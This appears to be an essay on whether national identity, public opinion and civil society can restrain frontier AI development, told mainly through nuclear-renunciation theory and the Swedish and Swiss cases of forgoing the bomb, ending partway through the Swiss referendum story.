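# National identity, public opinion and civil society as sources of restraint in frontier AI

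## What national restraint means and why states gave up nuclear weapons

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the training runs that produce them. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and answer questions on most subjects. It acquires these abilities in a training run, a long computation on many thousands of specialised chips. Frontier runs cost so much that few organisations attempt them. A few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and some Chinese ones, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, build most frontier models, and nearly all other countries are their customers.

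Some people want limits on frontier AI development. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Two worries recur in them, that the technology that brings benefits can also do great harm and that future models may have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Some researchers also worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Competition adds to the danger. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a technology race is especially dangerous when rivals are closely matched, and spending on safety can raise the overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. A company in such a race gains little by slowing down alone, which is one reason for campaigners to turn to governments. Many experts think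 the risks are exaggerated, and Hatz lists this disagreement as one difference between AI and nuclear weapons.

### Four kinds of national limit

A national limit is a restriction that a state places on building, hosting, selling or using frontier AI, without a treaty or another state forcing it to. It can take four forms.

A state can decline to build frontier AI by keeping public money and public laboratories out of training it, or by ruling out a national programme altogether. This makes a difference only if the country was already a serious candidate to build it.

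A state can restrict the AI developers on its territory through licences, compulsory safety tests, limits on the size of training runs or an outright ban. Such rules affect frontier development only in the few countries that have a frontier laboratory, and a company may respond by moving the work abroad.

A government with no AI developers at home can still influence foreign firms by requiring them to meet a standard before they sell to its residents. The larger the market, the more a firm loses by staying out. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example. Hatz notes that the Act draws on product-safety law, whereas proposals aimed at catastrophic risk more often borrow from nuclear governance.

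A state can also withhold inputs: chips, the machines that make chips, electricity, or sites for data centres. Several proposals in Hatz's review treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium needed to make a bomb. One, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", would have a group of states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and deny the inputs to states that don't join. A single country can also try to deny inputs, but the effect depends on how easily the buyer can find another supplier.

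Sweden and Switzerland could have tried to build nuclear weapons but in the end did not. Many accounts credit domestic forces, including how each country saw itself, what its public wanted and who campaigned. Scholars dispute how far nuclear history applies to AI, but that history includes the best-studied cases of states choosing to leave a powerful technology alone.

### Why so few states built the bomb

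Political scientists call it renunciation when a state gives up an option to build nuclear weapons that it had or could have had. Hedging is declining to build them while keeping the means to do so later. Both turned out to be far more common than governments once expected. According to Jacques Hymans's *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), American and other forecasters in the 1960s expected between fifteen and twenty-five nuclear-armed states by the end of the 1970s, and forecasters in the 1970s expected as many as thirty-five by the end of the 1980s. The number has stayed below ten, even though about thirty countries in the mid-1990s had the industry and expertise to build a bomb in a crash programme, according to an estimate cited in Scott Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996).

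The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) may partly explain why states gave up nuclear weapons. *Neutral Europe and the Creation of the Nonproliferation Regime*, by Lottaz and Iwama, describes the treaty as a bargain. Five states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may legally possess nuclear weapons, and all other members promise not to acquire them. In return, the other members receive access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment from the five to work towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out inspections. The treaty has 191 signatories. Small countries also helped bring it about, and the process began in 1958 with a United Nations initiative by Frank Aiken, the foreign minister of neutral Ireland. But members may withdraw on three months' notice, so the treaty alone cannot explain why so few have wanted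 to leave.

Sagan set out three models of how states decide whether to build nuclear weapons. He criticized one of them, the security model, which he saw as a near-consensus among American policymakers and scholars. It assumes that states have no higher authority to protect them. When a rival acquires the bomb, a strong state builds its own, and a weak one seeks a security guarantee, a promise by a nuclear-armed state to defend it. The model predicts restraint where a state faces no grave military threat or trusts its protector, and an end to restraint when either condition fails. Under this model, weapons should spread in a chain, with China's bomb leading to India's and India's to Pakistan's.

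Sagan objected partly to the method of this school's historians, who tend to observe a decision and then work backwards to a threat, or the easing of one, that must have caused it. They also rely on the word of leaders who have every reason to say they acted in the national interest. He also found cases that did not fit. Of the many European states capable of building a bomb in response to the Soviet threat of the 1950s, only France did. West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland did not build one, though most of them were in at least as much danger.

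In the domestic politics model, the bomb is useful to particular people inside the state, who can use a foreign threat to argue for it: nuclear scientists who want funds and prestige, parts of the armed forces, and politicians in search of votes. The model predicts that restraint will follow a change in who holds power at home, even if nothing changes abroad. Sagan's example is South Africa, which had built six bombs. President F. W. de Klerk asked for a report on dismantling them in September 1989, as soon as he took office and before the Berlin Wall fell, and officials burned the programme's records before the public learned of it. Sagan infers that the outgoing white government feared leaving the weapons to the African National Congress. In Argentina and Brazil, he credits restraint to new civilian governments backed by banks and exporters, which wanted access to world markets and had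 no use for expensive nuclear programmes. The security model would have predicted that Argentina would want the bomb more after losing a war to nuclear-armed Britain in 1982.

This is mostly politics among insiders, in which politicians may exploit mass opinion. Sagan concedes that nobody has a developed theory of when a coalition for or against the bomb will win. He gives campaigners a modest role, since the NPT supports a network of non-governmental organisations and of officials with careers invested in the treaty, who can argue against a bomb inside their own countries.

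The norms model is closer to what people mean when they credit national identity for restraint. It holds that governments acquire some things because a modern state is supposed to have them. Sagan compares nuclear weapons in this respect to national airlines, which very poor countries run at a loss. In the 1950s and 1960s the bomb was a mark of a modern state, and for Charles de Gaulle the one important question about France's arsenal was "Will France remain France?" By the 1990s, NPT membership carried the prestige instead. The model therefore predicts that states will abstain where abstention has become the mark of a respectable country, and that they will keep abstaining for some time after a new threat appears, because beliefs about proper conduct change slowly.

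Sagan argues that campaigners may start a norm, but that it has significant influence only once powerful states take it up, as the movement against the slave trade needed the British navy. His main example of nuclear restraint, Ukraine, also combines norms with power. Ukraine became independent in 1991 with more than 4,000 nuclear weapons on or under its soil, and by June 1996 it had none. Ukrainian officials argued that giving them up was the best route to international standing, since the states that had most recently sought the bomb were North Korea, Iran and Iraq. The United States and its allies also made clear that keeping the weapons would be economically ruinous. In Sagan's account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty made this threat more credible. It also made it easier for Ukraine to accept American money, as help in keeping an international commitment. He concluded that each model explains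 some cases well and others badly.

### Identity and norms at closer range

National identity usually means a widely shared picture of what kind of country one's own is, which makes some policies seem fitting and others not. In *Leaders’ national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, the theoretical chapter of his book, Hymans (2006) finds this too vague to explain a decision. He argues that a shared identity may rule out some options, but its symbols and memories allow many readings, and the decision depends on the one the leader has adopted by the time he or she takes office. Hymans calls this a national identity conception, meaning the leader's sense of what the nation naturally stands for, and how high it naturally stands, compared with particular others.

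Hymans classifies leaders on two scales. The first is whether the leader sees the nation and its main rival as flatly opposed or as different members of some larger community. He calls the latter view "sportsmanlike", because people can compete hard within shared rules. The second is whether the leader regards the nation as at least the rival's equal (a "nationalist", in his usage) or as naturally below it (a "subaltern"). Combining the scales gives four types of leader, with different policies expected from each.

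| The leader's conception | Seek the bomb? | Seek independent nuclear technology? | Seek a superpower's guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppositional nationalist | Likely | Likely | Ambiguous to likely |
| Oppositional subaltern | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Sportsmanlike nationalist | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Sportsmanlike subaltern | Unlikely | Unlikely | Ambiguous to unlikely |

Hymans argues that only the oppositional nationalist seeks nuclear weapons, out of fear and pride. Fear magnifies the threat, makes action feel urgent and creates a wish for some symbol of power. Pride makes the leader confident that the nation can build the weapon and handle it without accidents, and can do so alone. Such a leader does hardly any calculating before deciding. An article from Smith College, where Hymans taught, gives the example of Atal Behari Vajpayee, who within weeks of becoming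 India's prime minister in March 1998 told his officials that "there was no need for much thought", and went on to test nuclear weapons. Hymans adds that the state also needs some nuclear experience and must be in fairly intense dealings with the rival, and that the leader must control the machinery of government.

National identity can therefore lead a state towards the bomb as well as away from it, and national pride alone doesn't determine which. A sportsmanlike nationalist may well build an impressive civilian nuclear industry and resent the NPT for dividing states into haves and have-nots, which looks very much like hedging to outsiders. The theory also makes restraint easier to explain. If most leaders never wanted the bomb, abstention is normal and doesn't take a campaign to achieve. This is awkward for anyone hoping that public opinion or activism will restrain a government, because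 Hymans gives the public little part in the decision beyond supplying the national self-images from which a future leader picks one.

Maria Rost Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) draws on social psychology to distinguish three ways a norm can affect a government's choice about nuclear weapons. Leaders may be persuaded that the weapons are wrong, or useless for a country like theirs. They may still want the weapons but conform because they value other states' approval and fear shame and isolation. Or they may identify with states they admire and copy them. All three lead to abstention while social pressure lasts, but if it eased, a government that had only conformed would have reason to reconsider.

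Other scholars hold that superpower guarantees and pressure mainly explain nuclear restraint. They argue that a state abstains because a stronger one protects it, or because that protector can threaten to withdraw its protection, cut off aid or impose sanctions, and that states can easily talk of identity and norms once they are safe. Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, re-examines Sagan's cases and finds that security concerns underlay each. Ukraine insisted on written assurances and got them in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994. Indian Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri asked the superpowers for nuclear guarantees after China's 1964 test, and the failure to obtain satisfactory ones helped to settle the domestic argument in favour of a test. (Sagan, by contrast, saw no consistent Indian effort to secure a guarantee.) Argentina's turn to democracy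 owed much to its defeat by Britain. North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its programme, against its military's advice, in exchange for a deal with Washington that included security guarantees and economic help. Farago does not deny that domestic politics and norms matter, but he argues that security concerns shape them. His present-day warning is South Korea, a democracy where public opinion may favour a national bomb and where the United States works hard to offer reassurance.

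### Three questions to put to any case

These accounts can all fit the same event, since a country that forgoes nuclear weapons usually has a protector, a flattering self-image and some campaigners. Three questions help to tell the accounts apart, and they apply equally to nuclear weapons and AI.

A decision not to build a technology counts as restraint only if the country could have built it. To judge this for nuclear weapons, Hymans uses a checklist adapted from work by Stephen Meyer and Richard Stoll. It includes experience in mining and metallurgy, 200 megawatts of installed electrical capacity, domestic production of steel and nitric acid, a heavy construction industry, and engineers with three years' practice in running a reactor. A comparable list for frontier AI would include chips, electricity, money and experienced researchers. A government that lacks most of these is not showing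 restraint when it announces that it will not build a frontier model.

Timing and who took part in the decision are the best evidence of whether identity, opinion or campaigning changed it or only accompanied it. Sagan reports that Ukrainian polls showed support for keeping the weapons rising from 18 per cent in May 1992 to as much as 45 per cent in the summer of 1993, but Ukraine gave them up anyway. In India, 90 per cent of those who had heard of the 1974 test said they were personally proud of it, and support for Prime Minister Indira Gandhi rose by a third within a month. Gandhi may have counted on that enthusiasm, but it came after the test, so the poll cannot show that she did. The scientists who pressed for the test say they do not know her motive.

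One test of national restraint is whether the decision limited anything that would otherwise have happened. Hymans applies this test to the NPT, asking whether it stopped states that would have built the bomb or confirmed the choice of states that were already abstaining. He leans towards the latter, because many more states could build the bomb than had built it even before the treaty became a real factor in the mid-1970s. This test is harder for a limit on AI to pass. One fewer nuclear arsenal is a gain whatever the neighbours do. But if a government bans a training run and the company carries it out across the border, then sells the finished model to residents of the first country, the ban has mostly just moved the training elsewhere.

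## Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons

Sweden spent about twenty years preparing to build nuclear weapons without deciding to build them. Military research began in 1945, and a public argument followed in 1954. The government then postponed the decision several times, refused to fund further preparations in 1966 and signed the NPT in 1968. Sweden was neutral throughout, and its policy was to stay out of military alliances and wars between other states. The Social Democrats governed for the whole period, and Tage Erlander, who initially supported the bomb, was prime minister from 1946 to 1969.

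The historian Thomas Jonter has supplied most of the evidence on the case. In *Sweden and the Bomb* (2001), he used declassified files from the National Defence Research Institute (FOA in Swedish) to establish how far the technical work had gone.

### Research inside a civilian programme

A few weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Sweden's military leaders asked FOA how the country might use the new technology. FOA's scientists answered in 1948 that Sweden could make a weapon for about 50 million kronor a year. They favoured plutonium, which forms in a reactor's uranium fuel. The government had set up a company, AB Atomenergi, in 1947 to develop nuclear power. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes a 1949 agreement under which FOA would study the weapon while Atomenergi built the reactors and a plant to extract the plutonium. The civilian programme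 could then supply the material if parliament ever wanted a bomb.

The planners wanted to be self-sufficient because the United States strictly controlled its nuclear exports. Sweden had plenty of low-grade uranium, so the planners chose reactors that run on natural uranium. Such reactors need heavy water to keep the chain reaction going, and Atomenergi hoped to buy it from Norway. Using the same reactors for electricity and weapons looked efficient in the early 1950s, but it later became the weapons programme's main weakness, because any change in the civilian plans disrupted the military ones.

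In November 1955 Torsten Magnusson, a department head at FOA, described a weapon of about 100 kilograms, containing 6 kilograms of plutonium, that would fit a missile or a torpedo. He expected production to take eight to ten years, perhaps two fewer if Sweden hurried. Jonter concludes that Sweden could have begun concrete preparations for manufacture then, two years earlier than other scholars had thought. FOA's eventual goal was 100 tactical weapons for battlefield use. When Sweden gave up the option in 1968, it still had no plutonium-extraction plant and no secure supply of heavy water. But it had the money and expertise to obtain both, so its decision not to build the weapons counts as restraint.

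### The 1954 report and a divided party

Until 1954 only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed these plans. That year Nils Swedlund, the supreme commander of the armed forces, argued for Swedish nuclear weapons in a public defence report. He wanted them mainly for use against an invading army, but also to deter an invasion. He argued that a country outside the alliances needed such weapons to defend its neutrality. Opponents of the bomb later also based a disarmament policy on neutrality. Swedes could therefore interpret their national identity as a reason for or against the bomb, as one would expect from Hymans's theory.

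The report forced the parties to take positions. In 1955 the Conservatives favoured acquiring the weapons, the Liberals leaned towards them without committing themselves, and the Centre Party had no position. The Social Democrats were divided. Erlander and the defence minister, Torsten Nilsson, had supported the bomb in the early years. Foreign Minister Östen Undén opposed it, arguing that it might provoke a preventive Soviet nuclear strike and that Sweden would do better to work for disarmament. The party's pacifist wing included the Federation of Social Democratic Women, chaired by Inga Thorsson.

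Erlander was unusually well prepared for the technical side of the argument. He had studied some physics at university, and an old friend, the physicist Torsten Gustafson, advised him on nuclear matters. But he didn't want a public debate while his party was divided. The government did not meet on the question until November 1955, and the Social Democratic party board took it up in February 1956.

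Erlander proposed that the board wait. He argued that Sweden did not yet know enough about production to need a decision, and that a Swedish bomb would complicate disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. The delay would give supporters time for technical preparation and opponents time to campaign. Thorsson told the board that her federation would oppose the bomb in public. She and another member, the cabinet minister Ulla Lindström, walked out in protest, but the board agreed to postpone a decision until 1958.

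### How the campaign worked

Thorsson could put pressure on Erlander through the party board, where she sat and he needed agreement, and through her federation, which organised local meetings against the bomb. She also wrote articles, spoke in parliament and in 1959 published a book, *No! to Swedish Atomic Weapons*. According to Jonter, Erlander helped the opponents by refusing to take a public side. He opened the question to debate among politicians, the press and peace organisations, which left Thorsson and Undén free to argue against nuclear weapons even though their own government had not yet ruled them out.

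A second campaign began outside the parties in 1958, when 21 well-known writers, academics and church leaders signed a petition. The campaign grew into the Action Group against a Swedish Atomic Bomb (AMSA). The group recruited across much of the political spectrum and sent academics and cultural figures to speak at meetings. It did not let communists speak for it or hold prominent positions, because supporters of the bomb could have used communist involvement to discredit the movement. Trade unions, churches, temperance societies and peace groups also publicly opposed the weapons. Swedish newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on the question between 1954 and 1959.

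Public opinion then changed considerably. The table combines the polls in Jonter's 2019 article with a later poll from his chapter in the collection edited by Lottaz and Iwama. Jonter gives the percentages but not the wording of the questions, so small differences between the years mean little.

| Year | For Swedish nuclear weapons | Against | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
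| 1965 | 17% | 69% | 14% |
| 1967 | 19% | 73% | Not given |

These figures suggest that public opinion did not initially force Erlander to hold back. A year after he first persuaded his party to wait, slightly more Swedes still supported the bomb than opposed it. His diary shows that he feared a split in the party, and his own views were changing too. The Japanese-language paper *スウェーデンと原爆* ("Sweden and the Atomic Bomb"; Jonter, 2020) cites a December 1957 entry from Undén's diary. Erlander had told Undén that he used to favour tactical nuclear weapons for Sweden but was now almost against them. At that point AMSA did not yet exist, and nearly two years had passed since Thorsson walked out of the board meeting.

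The campaign may have had more influence in the 1960s, when a government that wanted the bomb would have had to defy a large majority. Even then, it was only one possible cause of the swing in opinion. Jonter writes that Undén's disarmament work at the United Nations, where Sweden held a Security Council seat from 1957, also strongly influenced Swedish opinion. Voters may simply have followed the leaders of the parties they supported, and the polls cannot separate these influences.

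### Buying time with "protection research"

By 1958 FOA had done enough work for parliament to make a decision. FOA drew up two programmes. The "device programme" would lead to a prototype weapon in 1966. The "protection programme" would study how Sweden could defend itself against other countries' nuclear weapons. In July 1958 parliament followed the government's advice and funded only protection research. The Liberals and the Centre Party agreed that a decision on the bomb was premature. The Conservatives still wanted tactical weapons but did not press for a vote on them.

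The two programmes had much in common. FOA estimated that the device programme needed 395 people and 120 million kronor, and the protection programme 283 people and 100 million. Protecting a country against nuclear weapons requires knowing how they work, and much of that knowledge would also help to build them.

Erlander still had to hold his party together, so late in 1958 he set up a working group with members from both camps and chaired it himself. Its secretary was Olof Palme, who succeeded Erlander as prime minister in 1969. In December 1959 the group recommended that Sweden put off the decision until at least the mid-1960s and broaden protection research in the meantime, but do no research aimed directly at manufacture. Its members reasoned that Sweden would lose little by waiting, since serious design work depended on the civilian reactors and could not begin for several years.

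Both Social Democratic camps accepted this, and within days the Liberals and the Centre Party did too. Jonter regards the agreement as a turning point because it left the Conservatives as the only party siding with the Supreme Commander. The policy, a form of hedging, became known as "freedom of action".

In May 1960 the government formalised the limit in a directive that barred FOA from research aimed at producing "basic technical and economic information for the manufacture and testing of nuclear weapons". Defence Minister Sven Andersson also turned down FOA's request for 5.6 million kronor to study weapon design. Yet that spring and summer Atomenergi completed the detailed plans for a plutonium factory, including costs and staffing, that FOA had requested the previous September. FOA also advised the army on the smallest gun that could fire a nuclear shell.

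Swedes later argued about whether this was deception. The journalist Christer Larsson alleged that a few ministers, officers and scientists had misled parliament and part of the government. Olof Forssberg, who investigated for the government in 1987, found that FOA had always stayed within its limits. Jonter disagrees with both. He points out that parliament had never forbidden all knowledge that might help to build a bomb, and that members of its defence committee were entitled to see the secret papers, though most members of parliament did not know about the work. But he also concludes that FOA exceeded its limits on a few occasions between 1958 and 1962, and that "protection research" was partly a label that let the government avoid criticism.

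From the 1962/63 budget year, the ban no longer appeared in FOA's instructions. Jonter thinks ministers wanted more thorough preparation but thought it too risky to ask parliament for it, because opposition to the bomb had grown. If he is right, the campaign had by then made it harder to pursue the weapon openly but had not stopped the secret work.

### The end of the programme

In February 1962 a military study group recommended that Sweden acquire 100 nuclear weapons unless the great powers agreed to ban them. The civilian programme had fallen so far behind that the group now expected the first weapon in 1972. The group wanted to use a reactor under construction at Marviken, but soon learned that it would probably run on enriched uranium from the United States. American inspectors would then have the right to check how Sweden used the fuel, which ruled out making plutonium for a bomb.

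By 1965 Atomenergi was planning its reactors without regard to military needs, and a bomb would have required reactors of its own. In his 1965 defence report the Supreme Commander called the decision on whether to build one a political matter and asked only for research money. Some interest remained among senior officers, who complained that "freedom of action" meant little without practical preparations and discussed spending 50 million kronor on construction work and on storing raw materials. FOA prepared a matching research plan and asked for 6 million kronor. In its 1966 budget the government instead granted 3 million for other kinds of defence research. Jonter dates the real end of the programme to this refusal, since without the preparations Sweden could no longer build a bomb at a reasonable cost or within a reasonable time.

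The government formally renounced nuclear weapons in May 1968, when it told parliament that acquiring them was not in Sweden's interest. Nobody in the debate argued for them, though the defence bill left room to reconsider if such weapons became a normal part of small countries' armed forces. Sweden signed the NPT in August 1968 and ratified it in January 1970. FOA moved staff and equipment into materials research. It had closed its plutonium laboratory by 1972 and eventually poured its remaining heavy water down the drain.

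### Money, officers and the United States

Cost is the simplest rival explanation, but Sweden may have been able to afford the bomb. *Sweden and the erosion of the nuclear taboo* (2026), published by the Warsaw research institute OSW, argues that a neutral state could not sustain both nuclear weapons and large conventional forces. The 1962 study group, however, put the cost of 100 weapons and the means to deliver them at between 1.1 and 2 billion kronor, or about 5 per cent of the defence budget over ten years, and expected no serious cuts elsewhere. The group supported the bomb and had reason to understate the cost, but even double its estimate would not have been obviously out of reach.

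The armed services were less confident about how the costs would be divided. The army and navy expected most of the nuclear money to go to the air force. Some air force officers also had doubts because they feared losing the new fighter aircraft they had on order. The Kennedy administration was also moving away from massive retaliation, the doctrine that the United States would use nuclear weapons heavily at the start of a war, and Swedish planners began to reconsider how much Sweden needed its own. These arguments help explain why the Supreme Commander asked for so little in 1965, but not why the government also refused the preparations that officers and FOA wanted later that year.

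American policy made the Swedish programme more expensive and harder to hide. In 1960 the US National Security Council decided to prevent Sweden from acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States had also lowered the price of enriched uranium, on condition that buyers did not use it for weapons. Reactors using this fuel and ordinary water became a cheaper way to make electricity than Sweden's heavy-water design, which gave Atomenergi a commercial reason to abandon the technology the bomb depended on.

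It is less certain whether Washington cut the price for that purpose, though the effect on Sweden was much the same either way. In 1963 a Swedish scientist raised the suspicion with Glenn Seaborg, the head of the American atomic energy agency, who denied any political motive but said that the United States took a very negative view of a Swedish bomb. Jonter left the question open in 2001, but in his 2019 article he presents the price cut as a measure against the spread of nuclear weapons.

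Sweden also depended on the United States for conventional arms. During the 1950s it gained permission to buy American missile systems and manufacture them at home, and it risked losing this help if it defied Washington over nuclear weapons.

The last rival explanation is an American security guarantee. A National Security Council document of 1960 said that the United States should be prepared to help Sweden against a Soviet attack, as part of a NATO or United Nations response. OSW's analysts write that Sweden secretly received assurances, including nuclear ones. Jonter, who has used American as well as Swedish records, found no evidence that Washington ever told the Swedish government it intended to help. Swedish commanders seem to have inferred this from their contacts with American officers. According to Jonter's 2020 paper, most Swedish military planning after 1960 assumed that American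 help would come. That assumption made it easier for Swedish officers to give up on nuclear weapons, and for the Conservatives to follow them.

An American guarantee can explain only part of Sweden's decision, because Erlander first proposed delay in 1956 and had serious doubts by the end of 1957, before the American document existed. Military cooperation was already growing, so he may have counted on some American help, but the known reasons for his first postponement were the disarmament talks, the unfinished research and the split in his party. American protection and pressure explain more of what happened in the 1960s, when officers and Conservatives stopped pushing for the weapon and the civilian reactors stopped being a cover for it.

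### How Jonter weighs the causes

Jonter traces all the main causes to the decision to develop the weapon within a civilian power programme. This slowed the work, which gave opponents time to organise and persuade the political leadership. Meanwhile, international efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons gathered strength, and Swedish leaders came to prefer disarmament as a foreign policy. The programme also left Sweden dependent on American technology. In the 2019 article, Jonter also finds it hard to imagine the reversal without Erlander's skilful management. Hymans expects leaders to take office with a settled sense of the nation that determines whether they seek the bomb, but Erlander favoured the bomb when he took office and changed his mind only after about a decade of reading and argument.

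Alva Myrdal, a Social Democrat who ran Sweden's disarmament policy, was one of the best-known advocates of disarmament, but she attributed the reversal to military reasons as well as public opinion. According to Lottaz and Iwama, she told parliament in December 1969, when it was about to approve the NPT, that both public opinion and the military assessment had changed. She argued that the superpowers now had arsenals that a small state could hardly match, and that a country that might be drawn into their conflict gained nothing by having a few weapons of its own.

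The evidence suggests that activism played a sizeable but limited role. Thorsson and her allies made it politically risky for the governing party to decide early to build the bomb, and the resulting delay gave every other obstacle time to grow. If the reactors had been cheaper to run on Swedish uranium, or if the United States had been indifferent, the same delay might have ended with a stockpile of plutonium and a weapon ready to assemble.

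Jonter concludes that a slow, complex programme in an open democracy gives opposition time to form. That lesson transfers poorly to frontier AI. Swedish opponents had more than a decade between Swedlund's report and the 1966 budget, and the programme needed public money every year. A private company can complete a training run in months and needs no parliamentary vote to pay for it. Campaigners against frontier AI also usually have to persuade a government to intervene, whereas Swedish campaigners only had to persuade theirs to wait.

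### Disarmament leadership, NATO and the 2026 debate

Swedish leaders began to pursue disarmament as an alternative to the bomb well before they gave up the option of building one. In 1961 Undén proposed at the United Nations that countries without nuclear weapons jointly pledge not to acquire them, and he asked Myrdal to develop a disarmament programme. The following year Sweden joined the new disarmament committee in Geneva. The United States had supported its membership partly to strengthen opponents of the bomb inside Sweden. The weapons programme had given Swedish scientists expertise that few other non-nuclear countries had, and some of these scientists advised the delegation on detecting nuclear tests.

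Sweden also used its option to build nuclear weapons as a bargaining tool. Myrdal and Torsten Nilsson, by then foreign minister, warned that Sweden might need its own nuclear weapons if the great powers refused to commit to disarming. Jonter and Rosengren (2013), in *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War*, call this a double-track policy, in which Sweden promoted a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and kept its own option in case the effort failed. Brodén, Jonter and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament in the Nordic region*, describe disarmament diplomacy as "an exit" from the weapons plans for both sides of the domestic debate. Former supporters of the bomb could still see Sweden as a technically advanced country with a say in world security.

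This role outlasted the people who created it. In 1981 parliament voted unanimously to explore a Nordic zone free of nuclear weapons, and in 1982 Myrdal shared the Nobel Peace Prize. Brodén and colleagues show that the commitment to disarmament weakened after the Cold War, when Sweden moved closer to NATO and joined the European Union. When Sweden's disarmament representative left her post in 1991, neither the incoming Conservative-led government nor the Social Democrats who followed replaced her. In 1998 Sweden helped found a group of states pressing for total nuclear disarmament, but it left the group in 2013.

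Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led Sweden to apply for NATO membership, and it joined in 2024. In doing so, it gave up its policy of staying outside alliances and accepted the protection of American nuclear weapons. The Social Democratic government that applied declared that it had not agreed to the deployment of nuclear weapons on Swedish territory, and the parties that later took power supported that position. Sweden also joined NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. In October 2025 Swedish fighter aircraft took part for the first time in an exercise in escorting and protecting the alliance's nuclear missions.

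The taboo weakened further in early 2026. On 10 January the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* published an article calling for a debate on Swedish nuclear weapons. The article questioned whether Sweden could rely on the United States and raised concerns about political change in France and Britain. It also argued that Sweden should lead a Nordic discussion, citing the country's Cold War weapons programme as one of its qualifications. Later that month Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson confirmed that his government was talking to Paris and London about extending their nuclear protection to other European countries. In late February Defence Minister Pål Jonson said that Sweden should allow nuclear weapons on its territory in wartime, but did not specify whose. According to OSW, neither the United States nor France planned to station any there permanently.

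Swedes are still more opposed to developing their own nuclear weapons than to having American ones in Sweden. OSW reports Novus polling from January 2026 in which 68 per cent opposed developing Swedish nuclear weapons and 17 per cent supported it, almost exactly the same split as in 1965. 55 per cent opposed having American nuclear weapons in Sweden and 41 per cent supported it.

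## Switzerland's votes on nuclear weapons and its slow renunciation

Swiss voters twice refused to limit their government's power to acquire nuclear weapons. On 1 April 1962 they rejected a constitutional ban, which only 34.8 per cent supported. On 26 May 1963 they rejected a milder proposal to require a popular vote before any acquisition, with 37.8 per cent in favour. Switzerland still gave up the option. It signed the NPT in 1969 and ratified it in 1977, though official working groups continued until 1988. Public opinion is easier to credit in Sweden, where the public turned against the bomb while the government was moving away from it, than in Switzerland, where the government began its retreat a year after voters had rejected these limits.

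### The declaration of 1958

In 1946 the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government drawn from the main parties, set up a commission to study civilian and military uses of nuclear energy. The commission was made up of scientists and officials and attached to the defence ministry. Karl Kobelt, the defence minister, told parliament that the government had no plans for nuclear arms. In *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament*, a report for the Swiss government, Stussi-Lauterburg (1996) calls his statement a "rather liberal interpretation" of the commission's secret instructions.

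In the 1950s Swiss officers disagreed about how to fight a future war, as Benno Zogg explains in his chapter of the collection edited by Lottaz and Iwama. One camp, strongest in Zurich, wanted a mobile defence, in which the army would counter-attack, possibly on enemy territory, supported by a strong air force. Officers from Basel and Bern preferred to hold Swiss terrain against an invader. Nuclear weapons suited only the mobile plan. The Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising in 1956 and the launch of Sputnik in 1957 made the threat from the east look more serious. In 1957 the Swiss Officers' Society recommended tactical nuclear weapons, and a secret study commission under the chief of the general staff began work.

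On 11 July 1958 the Federal Council publicly declared that the army needed "the most effective weapons" to preserve Swiss independence and protect neutrality, and that these included nuclear weapons. It told the defence ministry to keep studying how to introduce them. *The New York Times* reported the next day that the Swiss would seek nuclear weapons. In August the Council explained that it had only decided in principle to keep examining the question.

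The ministers were more hesitant in private. Minutes of their meeting show that they wanted the weapons only for defence in an emergency and expected opposition in parliament. That October Rudolf Bindschedler, the foreign ministry's chief lawyer, told the Swedish ambassador that Switzerland would arm only if the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could no longer keep their monopoly. In 1960 Jakob Annasohn, the chief of the general staff, asked for permission to seek offers from all three powers and to propose cooperation on tests to France and Sweden. The Council refused and barred such enquiries without its permission. Switzerland was hedging, as Sweden was with its "freedom of action", but the Swiss government was much more public about its interest in the bomb.

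Supporters of Swiss nuclear weapons based their case on armed neutrality. A permanent neutral must keep foreign troops off its soil and has no allies to call on, so they argued that other states would respect its neutrality only if it could defend itself. Many Swiss believed that their army and neutrality had saved them from invasion in the Second World War. Supporters concluded that a credible defence in the nuclear age required nuclear weapons. The foreign ministry obtained an assessment of whether neutrality obliged a state to acquire them, but it was inconclusive.

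As in Sweden, opponents also appealed to neutrality. They argued that Switzerland, as a neutral country and the birthplace of the Red Cross, should not seek the bomb, and that acquiring it would violate neutrality and draw the country towards NATO.

### Two votes, two defeats

Swiss citizens who collect enough signatures can put a constitutional amendment to a national vote through a popular initiative. The amendment passes only with a majority of both voters and cantons, the member states of the federation. In May 1958 peace activists and several well-known Social Democrats founded the Swiss Movement against Atomic Armament, which used a popular initiative to propose an amendment that would have banned the manufacture, import, transit, storage and use of nuclear weapons on Swiss territory. Nearly 40 per cent of the signatures came from just three French-speaking cantons, Geneva, Vaud and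 Neuchâtel, according to *Die Mehrheit in der Deutschschweiz verhindert ein Atomwaffenverbot* (Bolliger 2010).

The initiative divided the Social Democrats, whose right wing publicly opposed it. A special party congress reached a compromise in October 1958: the party would oppose the ban and launch its own initiative, which would leave nuclear weapons legal but require a popular vote before the army acquired any (Bolliger 2010, *Das Volk überlässt den Entscheid über die atomare Bewaffnung dem Parlament*). The authorities took up this second proposal only after voters had decided on the first.

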